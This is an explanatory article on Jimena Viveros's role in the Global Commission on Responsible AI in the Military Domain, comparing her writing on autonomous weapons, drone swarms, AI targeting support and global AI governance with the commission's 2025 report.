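# Jimena Viveros and the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain

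## The commission and the record of her role in it

Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez is a Mexican international lawyer who works on artificial intelligence, weapons and the law of war. She was one of the 17 commissioners of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body that the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs launched in 2023 to advise states, armed forces and industry on military uses of AI. The commission ended its work in September 2025 with its report *Responsible by Design*. The report's central idea, responsibility by design, is that developers and militaries should build legal and ethical compliance into an AI system from the start of development and maintain it throughout the system's life.

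The chair and commissioners share responsibility for the report, and none of them signed a chapter. Readers have to infer Viveros's own contribution from the commission's credits, her publications and the report's citations of them, similarities between the report's recommendations and her earlier proposals, and her public remarks.

### The REAIM summits and the Dutch commission

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of intergovernmental summits. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. It closed with a Call to Action, a short document on the risks and opportunities of military AI. By GC REAIM's count, 58 states endorsed it. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, where 63 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action, which outlined steps for putting responsible practices into effect and ways global governance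 might develop. States endorse such documents without ratifying them, so neither is binding as a treaty would be. A third summit followed in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, with Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands as the lead governments, according to *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

The Dutch government announced the commission at the first summit and gave it an initial two-year term. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, ran the secretariat. HCSS describes the mandate as promoting mutual understanding among the communities that work on military AI, and thereby supporting "norm development and policy coherence". In other words, engineers, officers, lawyers and diplomats were holding separate conversations, and the ministry wanted a body to connect them. The final report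 was to settle what these groups understand by responsible military AI, what that requires at each stage of a system's life, and which governance mechanisms could achieve it.

According to GC REAIM, earlier international efforts had also mostly dealt with either civilian AI or autonomous weapons alone, and had neglected other military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis, command systems, cyber operations, logistics and training. The commission took on the whole military domain.

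### Weapons, decision support and the law

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. GC REAIM's examples include ship-mounted guns that automatically detect and destroy incoming missiles, which more than 40 states have deployed since the 1980s, and Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air until it finds a radar to destroy. A group of governmental experts negotiates over lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

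A decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions, such as possible targets, to a person who makes the decision. The commission sorted these systems' functions into describing a situation, predicting how it may develop, and prescribing what to do. Its example was a command system that Singapore's armed forces are testing and gradually deploying, in which algorithms match weapons to targets and propose strike options. The distinction between decision support and an autonomous weapon is clear in principle but blurs when the person approves whatever the software recommends, a habit known as automation bias. The commissioners therefore gave decision support its own case study.

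Two bodies of international law matter most here. The first, the law on the use of force (*jus ad bellum*), consists of the UN Charter rules on when a state may resort to force. The Charter prohibits force against another state except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Some lawyers also count the consent of the affected government as an exception. A state that invokes self-defence must show that force was its last resort, that the scale of its response fits the attack, and that it acted during the attack or soon after.

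International humanitarian law, or *jus in bello*, governs conduct once an armed conflict exists, whoever started it. Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and never to target civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. (In the law on the use of force, proportionality instead measures the response against the attack that provoked it.) Precaution requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or minimize civilian harm. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions adds a duty to review new weapons for legality before using them.

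A strike by a drone that crosses a border and picks its own target can violate the law on when states may use force without violating the law on how they fight, or the reverse. The strike may hit a purely military object with no civilian nearby and still be an unlawful use of force, because the state had no right to attack. Or the state may be acting in lawful self-defence while the drone kills people misidentified as soldiers. Most public argument about autonomous weapons concerns the second case, and fewer people work on the first. Viveros has worked on both.

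### How the commissioners produced the report

Byung-se Yun, a former foreign minister of South Korea, chaired the commission. He writes in his foreword that he was asked to chair it in early 2024, about a year after its launch. The 17 commissioners under him included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, the head of Ghana's data protection commission, a brigadier general from Singapore's defence ministry and several professors of international law. An expert advisory group of 31 people supported them.

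The commissioners first met in person in Washington on 8 and 9 July 2024, around the time of that year's NATO summit (HCSS, 2024). They met again in Seoul on 11 September, directly after the second REAIM summit, and in Stellenbosch, South Africa, in November. HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* lists further meetings in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and The Hague in June. The five meetings took place in five regions within a year, and most came with a public or semi-public symposium for local experts.

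The commission's influence on the summits themselves is less certain. In its 2025 paper for the UN Secretary-General, *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the commission says it contributed to the Blueprint for Action. In its final report, from later that year, it makes the more modest claim that commissioners and experts took an active part in the Seoul summit and exchanged knowledge there that informed the report.

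Outsiders commented on the draft in two rounds. In February and March 2025 the commission held what it called a red-teaming exercise, in which they looked for weaknesses in the text. In July and August it used a silent procedure, a diplomatic practice under which a text stands unless someone objects before a deadline. GC REAIM thanks the commenters from both rounds in a single list, which doesn't show who commented in which round. The list includes the Dutch foreign ministry, which had created the commission, and defence or foreign ministries from Kenya, the United Kingdom, Spain, South Korea and Singapore. It also includes people from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the NATO Innovation Fund, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

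Sofia Romansky, an analyst at HCSS, kept the master text throughout and is credited as penholder and project coordinator. In diplomacy, a penholder turns competing suggestions into sentences that everyone can accept. Any wording that a commissioner proposed in 2024 had to pass through her, the other drafters, two rounds of comment and at least half a dozen governments before it was published.

### Viveros and her credited roles

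Before joining the commission, Viveros worked in courts and ministries. She studied law at the Iberoamerican University in Mexico City and public international law at Leiden. The most detailed account of her career is *Jimena Viveros*, a profile from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental group of experts. It covers her work at the International Criminal Court, the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the UN mission that verified the disarmament of the FARC guerrillas in Colombia. According to the OECD's *Jimena Viveros*, she was chief of staff and head legal adviser to Justice Loretta Ortiz at Mexico's Supreme Court. She also held director-general-level posts in Mexico's security ministry and federal tax prosecutor's office. She founded and runs IQuilibriumAI, a consultancy on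 AI, peace and security, and sat on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which published *Governing AI for Humanity* in 2024. Her doctoral thesis at Cologne, unfinished when ICRAC's profile appeared, is about how AI and autonomous weapons affect the law of international peace and security.

Viveros's seat on the UN advisory body connects her to the commission's stated purpose. Yun's foreword quotes that body's finding that none of the many existing documents on AI governance was truly global or comprehensive, and presents the commission's work as an attempt to help fill the gap. Viveros had therefore helped write the finding that Yun, as the commission's chair, took as a starting point. Her membership of both bodies does not show that she carried the idea from one to the other.

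The strongest evidence of her role is on the credits page of the commission's report. The commission divided its work into thematic workstreams, and the page lists eight commissioners who facilitated or co-facilitated them: Viveros, Stuart Russell, Bruce Watson, Jeroen van den Hoven, Denise Garcia, Mary Ellen O'Connell, Thompson Chengeta and Nehal Bhuta. It also lists the five members of the drafting committee: Chengeta, Garcia, van den Hoven, Viveros and Michael Horowitz. According to the credits, the facilitators and drafters all "played a central role" in shaping the report's structure and content.

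That phrase covers nine of the 17 commissioners, so by itself it does little to distinguish her. Only Chengeta, Garcia, van den Hoven and Viveros are on both lists, which makes her one of the four commissioners with the most formal responsibility for the text after the chair. She helped organise the discussion of a theme and sat on the committee that turned the discussions into a draft, so she was probably closer to the writing than most of her colleagues.

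It is harder to establish which theme she handled. Her ICRAC profile lists her as the commission's "Lead for the Broader Peace and Security Risks and Responses", but that title does not appear in the report's credits, which do not match facilitators to workstreams. HCSS, the commission's secretariat, describes her only as a commissioner in its biography of her. Its membership map places her alone in the Central America region, with no special function.

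Long stretches of the two biographies are nearly identical, so they evidently come from one text that she or her office supplied. The version on the commission's site lists her publications up to November 2024. The ICRAC version lists them up to March 2025 and adds both the lead role and a similar one on the UN advisory body, co-lead for peace and security. The title may therefore be missing from the older page only because nobody updated it. The claim is plausible, though it rests only on her own biography. She was certainly a facilitator or co-facilitator of something, the topic is that of her doctorate, and the report has a long section on peace and security to which such a workstream would naturally have contributed.

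The report attributes no passage to any one commissioner, so even a confirmed title would not show which parts Viveros wrote. Her legal background doesn't identify them either, because she was one of several lawyers involved. Chengeta sat on the drafting committee with her, and Bhuta and O'Connell, both professors of international law, facilitated workstreams. The commissioners also graded military uses of AI by their priority for governance, and a footnote attributes the grades to collective input from the meetings and the drafting process.

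The commission credited individual authors on some documents. A footnote to the GC REAIM submission to the UN says Chengeta wrote the first draft, with contributions from others. The members of the expert advisory group produced 19 policy notes with British funding, and the notes in HCSS's *GC REAIM Expert Policy Note Series* carry their authors' names. The final report's disclaimer, by contrast, places responsibility for the views, recommendations and conclusions solely with the chair and commissioners. The outside experts are therefore not responsible for them, and Viveros shares responsibility with the other 16 for the whole report, including any parts she argued against.

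Viveros, like every other commissioner, probably disagreed with parts of the final report. The submission to the UN, written while discussions were still going on, attributes some positions to "a number of" commissioners and experts, a phrase people use when others disagree. The final report mostly speaks for the commission as a whole. Between the two texts, the members settled their differences or agreed to leave them out, and the published credits do not record who conceded.

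## Her writing on weapons and targeting, and the report's use of it

GC REAIM's report cites at least five texts by Viveros in its footnotes. She signs most of her publications as Viveros Álvarez. Four of the texts are about weapons, force and targeting: a 2021 study of accountability, a 2023 book chapter on the use of force, and two essays from 2024, one on drone swarms and one on targeting software. She published the first three before the commissioners first met in July 2024, and the fourth that September. The fifth text is about UN governance.

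Whoever drafted or edited a passage that cites Viveros used her work, or at least thought it belonged there, but she did not necessarily write the passage. The citations also do not set her apart, since the commissioners cited one another freely, and cited Garcia and Chengeta about as often as her. Comparing what she argued with the sentence her text is supposed to support is more useful. The two match only loosely in all four cases, for different reasons.

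### Who answers for a machine's mistake

The accountability gap is the worry that courts will find nobody to hold responsible for an unlawful act in which a machine played a decisive part. Viveros Álvarez (2021), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, called it a conundrum. A follow-up article, Viveros Álvarez (2022), aimed to propose solutions and had the international responsibility of states as a main theme. The core of the problem, according to Viveros Álvarez (2024) in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, is that a machine cannot be liable. It becomes hard to say who is liable if no human controls the choice of target.

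The obvious candidates for responsibility are the operator, the commander, the manufacturer and the state. For the serious crimes that international courts try, prosecutors generally have to prove what the accused intended or knew. If an operator launches a weapon at a column of tanks and it then attacks a bus, the operator may have intended nothing unlawful. GC REAIM keeps the requirement to prove a mental state. Viveros Álvarez wrote on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that armed forces often justify civilian deaths as collateral damage by claiming that they "believed" the system was reliable. An honest belief of that kind can defeat a charge that depends on intent.

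Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, which a machine does not do, and GC REAIM warns against stretching the doctrine to cover machines. Commanders remain liable for their own orders, but proving what they knew is again difficult. The commissioners note that international law imposes no direct liability on companies, so they can only urge developers to design responsibly.

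The law is more settled for states, which answer for what their own forces do even when an autonomous system made the particular decision. But state responsibility leads to reparations, not prison, and someone must first prove what happened. *State International Responsibility for Autonomous Weapons and Cyber Operations* denies that there is a gap in the law and describes the problem as an "operational accountability deficit", in which opaque technology and scattered supply chains make attribution hard to prove. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, also disputes that mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them, must always leave an accountability gap.

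Viveros can accept much of this, since she would have little reason to propose solutions to a gap she thought permanent. The important disagreement is over whether evidence or a rule is missing. Good logs, and investigators with access to them, would mostly close a gap in evidence, but states would need to negotiate a missing rule.

The commission (GC REAIM) cites Viveros's 2021 study for a sentence conceding that AI may support legal compliance in theory, but holding that "empirical evidence reveals repeated failures to meet IHL obligations in practice" (IHL is international humanitarian law). Supporting that claim requires research that examined military operations and documented breaches. The report's later pages on responsibility, where one would expect to find her study, instead cite an article by Chengeta on the accountability gap.

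A legal study from 2021 is poor evidence for the incidents the report refers to. The commissioners go on to list misclassified civilians, missing proportionality assessments and weakened precautions, particularly in AI-assisted targeting. They say such software is reportedly in wide use in Gaza and the Russia-Ukraine war, but her study appeared before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and before the present war in Gaza, which began in 2023. The footnote also cites all 61 pages of the study, so readers cannot tell which incidents the drafters had in mind. For the list of failures itself, the commissioners cite a survey of AI policies in 80 countries, which is not really a study of targeting either.

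The claim may still be true, but it needed support from investigations of particular strikes, and the drafters cited only a lawyer's analysis and a policy survey. They were careless with other people's work too. On the same page, GC REAIM treats as established that autonomous weapon systems have a "war bias", citing a paper about the use of language models, the software behind chatbots, in military and diplomatic decision-making.

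### When a machine uses force across a border

Viveros's 2023 chapter, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Use of Force*, appeared in a collection on AI, crime and war edited by Nathalie Rébé. GC REAIM cites it to support the point that military AI must comply with applicable international law. The commission's lawyers would all have accepted this point, which does not depend on the chapter's argument.

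The commissioners take up a harder subject in the report's next paragraph, where they apply the tests for self-defence to AI. The footnotes there cite a chapter that Chengeta co-wrote, the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, and the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on US support for the Nicaraguan contras. They do not cite Viveros's chapter, whether or not it shaped the paragraph.

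The tests are harder to apply when a machine acts. Software that fires back within seconds does so before anyone can consider a peaceful option, so officials would have to judge necessity in advance, when they set the system's rules. Engineers could limit the force of each response to keep it proportionate, but two automated systems responding to each other might still start a war without either exceeding its limit.

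The traditional formula for anticipatory self-defence, a doctrine lawyers dispute, requires a threat so urgent that it leaves "no moment of deliberation". GC REAIM quotes this formula, which was written with people in mind. A machine that never deliberates would always meet that part of the test, so the formula only works if the question is whether a human would have had time to think.

Attribution is harder when an armed group, rather than the state's own forces, uses a system the state supplied. The state must usually have had effective control over the group, and supplying a weapon is not enough to establish that. The commissioners discuss the danger that AI will speed up a crisis, but they treat it as a matter of stability and don't apply it to these legal tests.

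### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In the swarm essay, Viveros Álvarez argues that a large enough drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction, whatever munitions it carries, and that states should ban such swarms.

She uses "swarm" to mean a group of drones that share information and act as one, either under central command or by coordinating among themselves. Some can scout while others attack. The United States tested 103 small Perdix drones in California in 2016. In May 2021, she writes, Israel became the first country to openly deploy a swarm, which located Hamas militants and relayed their positions to missile units on the ground.

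Her criteria start from a 1977 UN General Assembly resolution that defines weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The resolution doesn't explain what separates these from conventional arms, so she draws on dissenting opinions on nuclear weapons at the International Court of Justice, by Judge Shahabuddeen in 1996 and Judge Cançado Trindade in 2016. The judges describe a capacity to "kill millions" in a single use, and effects that nobody can confine to military targets. These dissents carry less authority than a ruling of the court.

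A swarm can grow from a few drones to thousands, and Viveros Álvarez argues that at some size its destructive power matches that of the weapons already on the list. By then its operator has lost control, because nobody can follow thousands of drones at once. Loss of control makes the swarm unpredictable and therefore indiscriminate, and the law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets. A single faulty drone could also spread its error, so if it mistook a school bus for a target, the others might start attacking school buses.

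She anticipates the reply that AI can tell civilians from soldiers. She answers that biased and brittle software cannot do so reliably, and that such a swarm would never pass the legal review that Article 36 requires. She does not count a small cluster of drones as a weapon of mass destruction. If the cluster carries a chemical agent, the weapon is the agent, which the drones only deliver.

Calling swarms weapons of mass destruction matters to Viveros because the label carries a stigma that might deter governments. In her view, the treaties that keep such weapons out of space and off the seabed would apply to swarms immediately. Widespread attacks on civilians with swarms could also count as crimes against humanity, which courts can prosecute even in peacetime, when humanitarian law does not apply.

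There is a good case against the label. If each drone carries a charge that kills one person, a swarm of 5,000 kills at most about 5,000 people, far short of millions. Viveros could answer that the 1977 resolution lists chemical weapons, which have never killed millions in one attack either. But then the label must rest on something other than the death toll, presumably the weapon's indiscriminate nature, and her argument is weakest on that point. Nerve gas drifts with the wind, while a drone flies to a target, and Viveros herself describes swarms as highly precise. Even a very large swarm would endanger few civilians if it attacked warships far out at sea.

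An operator also doesn't need to watch every drone to control a swarm. Gunners don't steer each shell, but their commanders limit the area, the duration and the kind of target, and they could do the same with drones. Her points about error and contagion are good reasons to think that many swarm attacks in cities would be unlawful, but they don't show that the weapon is unlawful everywhere. And if a large enough quantity of ordinary explosives counts as a weapon of mass destruction, then artillery does too, which would weaken the stigma she hopes to extend to swarms.

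Viveros had written that swarms are weapons of mass destruction, but GC REAIM did not adopt that label. In a passage on proliferation, it cites her essay only for concerns about technologies that "could generate effects on the scale of WMD", with AI-enabled swarms as the example.

Even that fits poorly with a rule they had highlighted five pages earlier, that nobody should label something a risk of AI because of what systems could "potentially do". GC REAIM cites no test or incident involving swarms on this scale, only her essay and a Security Council resolution on proliferation. One can defend the sentence on the grounds that it reports a concern without endorsing it, and that arms control would be of little use if governments had to wait for the first massacre. The 1977 resolution itself covered weapons that did not yet exist. But if that defence is right, the rule is too strict as written,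 and the commissioners didn't follow it elsewhere. They gave a whole box to artificial general intelligence and human extinction, scenarios they call speculative.

Meanwhile, China and Russia in particular are putting more and more resources into swarming drones, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (March 2026). This makes large swarms more likely, but it doesn't show whether they would do what Viveros fears.

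### Software that recommends targets

Her fourth text, *The Risks and Inefficacies of AI Systems in Military Targeting Support*, is about decision support, the use of AI to help people select targets. Viveros Álvarez wrote that debate had centred on autonomous weapons while armed forces were already using AI in this way. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the same narrow focus in the UN weapons talks, where some have argued that the existing mandate could cover decision support.

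Much of the post lists ways the software can go wrong. Training data that lacks diversity may lead a system to single out an ethnic group or treat every civilian man as a combatant. A brittle system, one that copes badly with situations absent from its training data, might classify all ambulances as targets after fighters misuse one. A system may also detect patterns that do not exist, or pursue the elimination of enemy fighters at the expense of limits on civilian harm. Developers also increasingly train systems on data generated by other AI systems, which she calls a black box within a black box.

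Her main example is a hypothetical system that looks for an enemy commander's collaborators by tracking their movements, intercepted calls, photographs and social media contacts, and then recommends bombing the building where they live. It could flag someone who merely went to the same school as a fighter. Viveros Álvarez adds that technology companies may be selling models already trained on personal data to armed forces, and that the drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions did not have such data in mind.

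When software recommends targets, a human still decides whether to strike, but Viveros Álvarez doubts that this helps much, because time pressure encourages automation bias. The faster the software produces targets, the less time people have to check each one, until all they do is press a button. For this reason, she thinks decision support in targeting could affect far more lives than autonomous weapons.

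She also argues that a low error rate would not be reassuring. For example, if 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, an army that strikes 100 recommended targets a month makes 5 mistakes. If the software lets it strike 2,000, it makes 100, and the error rate would have to fall to 0.25 per cent to bring that back down to 5. The argument depends on the software increasing the number of strikes. If an army would have struck 2,000 targets anyway, the relevant question is whether its officers would have made more mistakes without the software. Her post gives no measured error rates for the software or for officers working without it.

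Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons, bases his case on that comparison, pointing to the biases and negative emotions of human soldiers. Bo replies that comparing humans with machines is flawed to begin with. That seems right at least for decision support, where a person and a program choose the target together and each can make the other perform worse.

The more practical reply to Viveros is that the same kind of software can protect civilians. GC REAIM accepts that AI may help commanders estimate collateral damage and identify feasible precautions, and mentions locating civilians and finding safe corridors as other possible uses. The ICRC, on whose blog she had published, argued similarly in its 2025 submission to the UN that decision support may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm if it is properly designed and used. These claims are partly compatible with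 hers, because most of her objections concern programs that nominate buildings as targets rather than programs that estimate how many people are inside.

The commissioners found little evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* goes further, stating that new military technologies, including AI, often increase risks instead of making battlefields safer for civilians. In March 2026, the Lieber Institute reported that autonomous weapons were spreading among major powers, but that doesn't show how accurately people choose targets with software. Wider use strengthens Viveros's argument about volume, but only investigations of actual strikes, with access to the software's recommendations, could determine whether civilians are worse off.

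Armed forces seldom allow that access. Viveros Álvarez complains that they keep training data and system details secret on national security grounds, which makes oversight futile. She wants decision support to go through Article 36 reviews as rigorous as those for any weapon, though she doubts that the reviews are enough for systems that keep changing in use. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement by Article 36, a campaign group named after the review provision, calls for new rules requiring states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results, and preventing such systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. Her own demand is less exact, because she opposes any reliance on AI in targeting but then concludes that effective human judgement must be a "hard requirement" throughout any operation. An army could claim to meet that requirement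 while still using the software.

The commission splits its case study on decision support into two parts, 14 pages apart, and cites her post only in the first. It cites the post to support dividing the software's functions into description, prediction and prescription. Her post does not make that division, so the more likely source is the other work in the same footnote, a review of military decision support by Anna Nadibaidze and colleagues.

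Her post would have fitted the second part much better, since that part is about bias and deference. GC REAIM describes automation bias there much as she does, and adds three related problems that she does not discuss under those names: people hand their thinking over to the machine (cognitive offloading), stick to its first estimate of casualties after new data contradicts it (anchoring), and over time lose the ability to assess proportionality unaided. The footnotes cite Jessica Dorsey, Marta Bo, Laura Bruun and others, but not Viveros.

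Yet the second part opens by saying that decision support can introduce "risks and inefficacies". "Inefficacies" is an unusual word, and the phrase is the title of her post. Perhaps the drafters split a single case study in two and left her footnote in the wrong half. She may have supplied the phrase as a member of the drafting committee, or Romansky or another drafter may have taken it from the post. It is the closest match to her wording in the passages that draw on her four texts.

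Shared themes are weaker evidence than shared wording that the report drew on her writing. Like her post, the report's table of machine-learning limitations covers bias, brittleness, opacity and false outputs, but GC REAIM cites other authors for it. GC REAIM also notes that "hallucinations", a word she uses freely, is not an accepted technical term. Even the school bus in both of her 2024 essays also appears in the report's footnotes, in the title of a 2022 article that Garcia co-wrote about a weapon that mistook a school bus for an ostrich.

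## What the commission recommended and what she had proposed

The fifth text by Viveros in the report's footnotes, *Why Should the UN “Govern AI for Humanity”* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024), is about governing AI in general. It argues for binding global rules and an international body with the power to enforce them. The essay appeared on the law blog Opinio Juris in November 2024, two months after the UN advisory body's final report and ten months before the commission's. It sets out a full programme that readers can compare point by point with the commission's recommendations.

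### The regime Viveros wanted

Viveros starts from the many existing declarations, guidelines and principles on AI, and includes GC REAIM in her list of such efforts. She welcomes them but thinks having so many is itself a risk, because they overlap, contradict one another and leave gaps that people can exploit. Most are also non-binding soft law, which she calls "imperfect by design" because it works only while governments and technology companies choose to comply.

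Under her binding regime, developers would have to meet verifiable safety requirements. Export and import controls would keep unsafe models away from states and armed groups. Someone would be accountable at each stage from design to decommissioning, and people who were harmed would have remedies. Viveros also demands clear red lines, meaning uses of AI that states would prohibit, but this essay doesn't list any. She expects the new international body to help identify them.

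She calls that body an "AI Guardian". It would help states agree on rules, then monitor, verify and enforce them, and it would collect reports of AI incidents. She models its functions on those of existing organisations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change builds agreement on the science, and the civil aviation and maritime organisations harmonise standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons deal with technologies that have both peaceful and military uses.

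Governments usually leave military uses out of their AI rules, or promise to regulate civilian uses "first". Viveros Álvarez calls the division between civilian and military AI "illusory", because the same model can serve a company, a border force or an army. Criminal and terrorist groups can get open-source models as easily as anyone else. She adds that AI already puts human rights at risk in policing, the courts and border control. A regime for civilian AI alone would leave much of this unregulated.

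Her point about open-source models also counts against one of her proposals. Export controls come too late once a developer has published a model, and people can copy software far more easily than uranium. The chemical weapons treaty is a better precedent. It bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so industry can keep using them, and inspectors may visit commercial plants. But an equivalent for AI would require armed forces to show outsiders their software and data, which they seldom do.

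The commissioners cite the essay when they warn that military AI may be used outside armed conflict. They write that states may also use it in policing and in operations against pirates, terrorists, insurgents or organised crime. This citation fits better than those to her four texts on weapons and targeting, although Viveros mainly worries about criminals and terrorists using AI themselves.

The two texts are closest in wording on the first page of the report's introduction, which doesn't cite her. GC REAIM writes that AI "blurs the lines between the civilian and military domains". Viveros had written that AI's dual-use nature "intrinsically blurs the line between civilian and military applications". Many people who work on AI policy use this phrase, so the similarity is weak evidence that the drafters took it from her.

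In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, both for non-military uses only. Viveros and the commission both noted this limit. Her argument implies that states should widen the two bodies' scope, while the commission supported a similar but separate panel for military AI, with links to civilian work. That keeps the division she objects to, but if states negotiated everything together, a government that refused to discuss its weapons could also hold up rules for hospitals and banks.

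### The commission's recommendations

The report has three guiding principles. Military AI must comply with international law and be guided by widely shared ethical principles. Developers and armed forces must follow structured design and testing throughout a system's life, so that humans remain responsible for all critical decisions. Institutions must train and support the people involved to make informed choices.

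The second principle assigns "ultimate responsibility" to "human operators". This wording is odd because the commissioners warn that end-users may be unable to correct flaws that developers built in earlier, and they also hold commanders and states responsible.

Five core recommendations follow:

1. States, armed forces and developers should ground military AI in ethics and international law, in enough detail to identify unlawful uses.
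2. States should agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons stays under human control.
3. Governments should adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, backed by training and rigorous testing.
4. States, industry and civil society should hold a permanent dialogue. It could grow out of a yearly REAIM meeting and later move to an existing secretariat or the UN.
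5. Experts should form a central network that advises states, collects good practice and watches for new developments.

The second recommendation is weaker than its heading suggests, because the commissioners accept "national policy declarations" below it as an alternative to an international agreement. A public declaration can bind the state that makes it, as the International Court of Justice held in 1974 in a case about French nuclear tests, but only if the state intends to be bound. Most policy declarations are made without that intention, and a later government can withdraw them. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have already made commitments of some kind, according to GC REAIM, so they have little left to do if a declaration is enough.

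Two more proposals appear near the end of the detailed guidance for policymakers, which runs from basic steps to what the commissioners call more aspirational ones. The commissioners urge states to negotiate a legally binding AI incidents agreement, with some transparency about military AI in peacetime. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. After a series of accidents in the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met. The commissioners think it succeeded because it dealt with one specific way an unwanted war could start.

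Under the last proposal, states could work towards a framework convention, a treaty that typically sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. Alternatively, they could develop a soft-law framework with a mechanism for putting it into practice, modelled on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The commissioners describe a first step, preparatory discussions, only for the soft-law option.

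### Where the report falls short of her proposals

The commission and Viveros agree on a good deal. Both want accountability to cover a system's whole life, including its decommissioning, and want someone to collect information on AI incidents. Viveros complains that countries of the Global South are mostly passive observers of AI regulation, and the commissioners want an inclusive dialogue and help for states with less expertise.

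None of this shows that the ideas came from her. She asked for AI to be "safe-by-design", which resembles the commission's responsibility by design, but the commissioners took their life-cycle framework from a white paper by the IEEE Standards Association. They also cite 2015 work on designing technology around values, co-written by Jeroen van den Hoven, another member of the drafting committee.

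The two differ most over enforcement. Viveros says any form of governance would be "moot" without "muscle and teeth". GC REAIM's recommendations include only one sentence on a possible future AI agency, which could help promote standards as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. The commission also supports a scientific panel that would do similar work to the climate panel. So the commission proposed counterparts to the advisory and standard-setting bodies on Viveros's list, but not to the two that have inspectors.

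The commission's report mentions enforcement powers only in a footnote to the framework convention proposal, where the commissioners quote the UN advisory body's view that a stronger institution, able to monitor and enforce, "might become necessary" if the risks become more serious. Viveros belonged to both bodies, and neither called for her Guardian. Her essay came out between their two reports, so she had evidently not changed her mind after the first. The commission's report does not show whether she pressed for the Guardian within the commission.

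The commissioners also left out the export and import regime she had proposed. The closest they came was asking companies to develop ways to track the military repurposing of their systems, which governments could use when they monitor exports. The commissioners made no recommendation on remedies for victims.

The commission's most definite requests for binding law were not in her essay. She doesn't discuss nuclear weapons, and she asks for incidents to be reported, not for rules on how armed forces behave when their systems meet. The report's footnotes on the Incidents at Sea precedent cite an article by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. Horowitz sat on the drafting committee with Viveros.

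### The red line on autonomous targeting

The UN advisory body wrote in its final report that states need to identify red lines for unlawful uses, "including relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously". The commissioners quote this passage in a survey of non-binding norms. They note growing support for a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some uses and regulate the rest. But they don't recommend a ban on autonomous targeting. In their first core recommendation, they call for unlawful uses to be identified, but they don't say that autonomous targeting is one of them.

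The line isn't necessarily Viveros's own either. A preface to the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) describes the text as a "majority consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point. She probably did endorse this line, since in her post on targeting software she opposes any reliance on AI in targeting.

The commission had reason to hesitate, because the red line, taken literally, might cover the automatic naval guns already in wide use, depending on what counts as AI. But the commissioners could have proposed a narrower ban. The ICRC has argued since 2021 for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. The commissioners cite that position but don't say whether they agree with it.

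### How the wording changed during 2025

The commission set out earlier versions of some of these positions in a submission to the UN Secretary-General earlier in 2025, before the final report. The submission contained no concrete proposals, so some differences in detail are to be expected, but some positions also changed in substance.

In the submission, GC REAIM reported that "a number of" commissioners and experts saw the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications as a red line. By September the commission as a whole supported a much narrower recommendation, which covers only the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. An AI system that analyses radar data and warns a president of incoming missiles would cross the earlier red line but not violate the later recommendation, as long as the president decides whether to fire. The commission even notes in its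 final report that AI might give leaders more warning time. It may have had to narrow the proposal to get everyone to support it.

The submission says only that members had "discussed ideas such as" an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, but the later report recommends that states draft and negotiate a binding one.

The commissioners became more cautious on two subjects that matter to Viveros. In the submission, they wrote that large autonomous weapon systems, such as swarms of anti-personnel devices, risked "creating a new category of weapons of mass destruction". This is close to the argument of her swarm essay, although Chengeta wrote the first draft. They dropped that wording from the final report. They also called binding regimes "challenging" for a general-purpose technology in the submission, but saw possible opportunities for "rigorous monitoring, verification, and enforcement mechanisms"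 modelled on arms control. In the report, they moved enforcement to the footnote.

### Whether the commission asked for enough

The submission also contains many of the arguments for a cautious text. Many states don't want outsiders to examine their military technology, and GC REAIM accepts that they have legitimate security reasons. States, companies and international organisations distrust one another and disagree about regulation. The commissioners therefore wrote recommendations that any state could adopt. An army can start testing its software properly and logging its use without waiting for a treaty. Those logs would also help a later treaty, because inspectors would need them to check what a system did.

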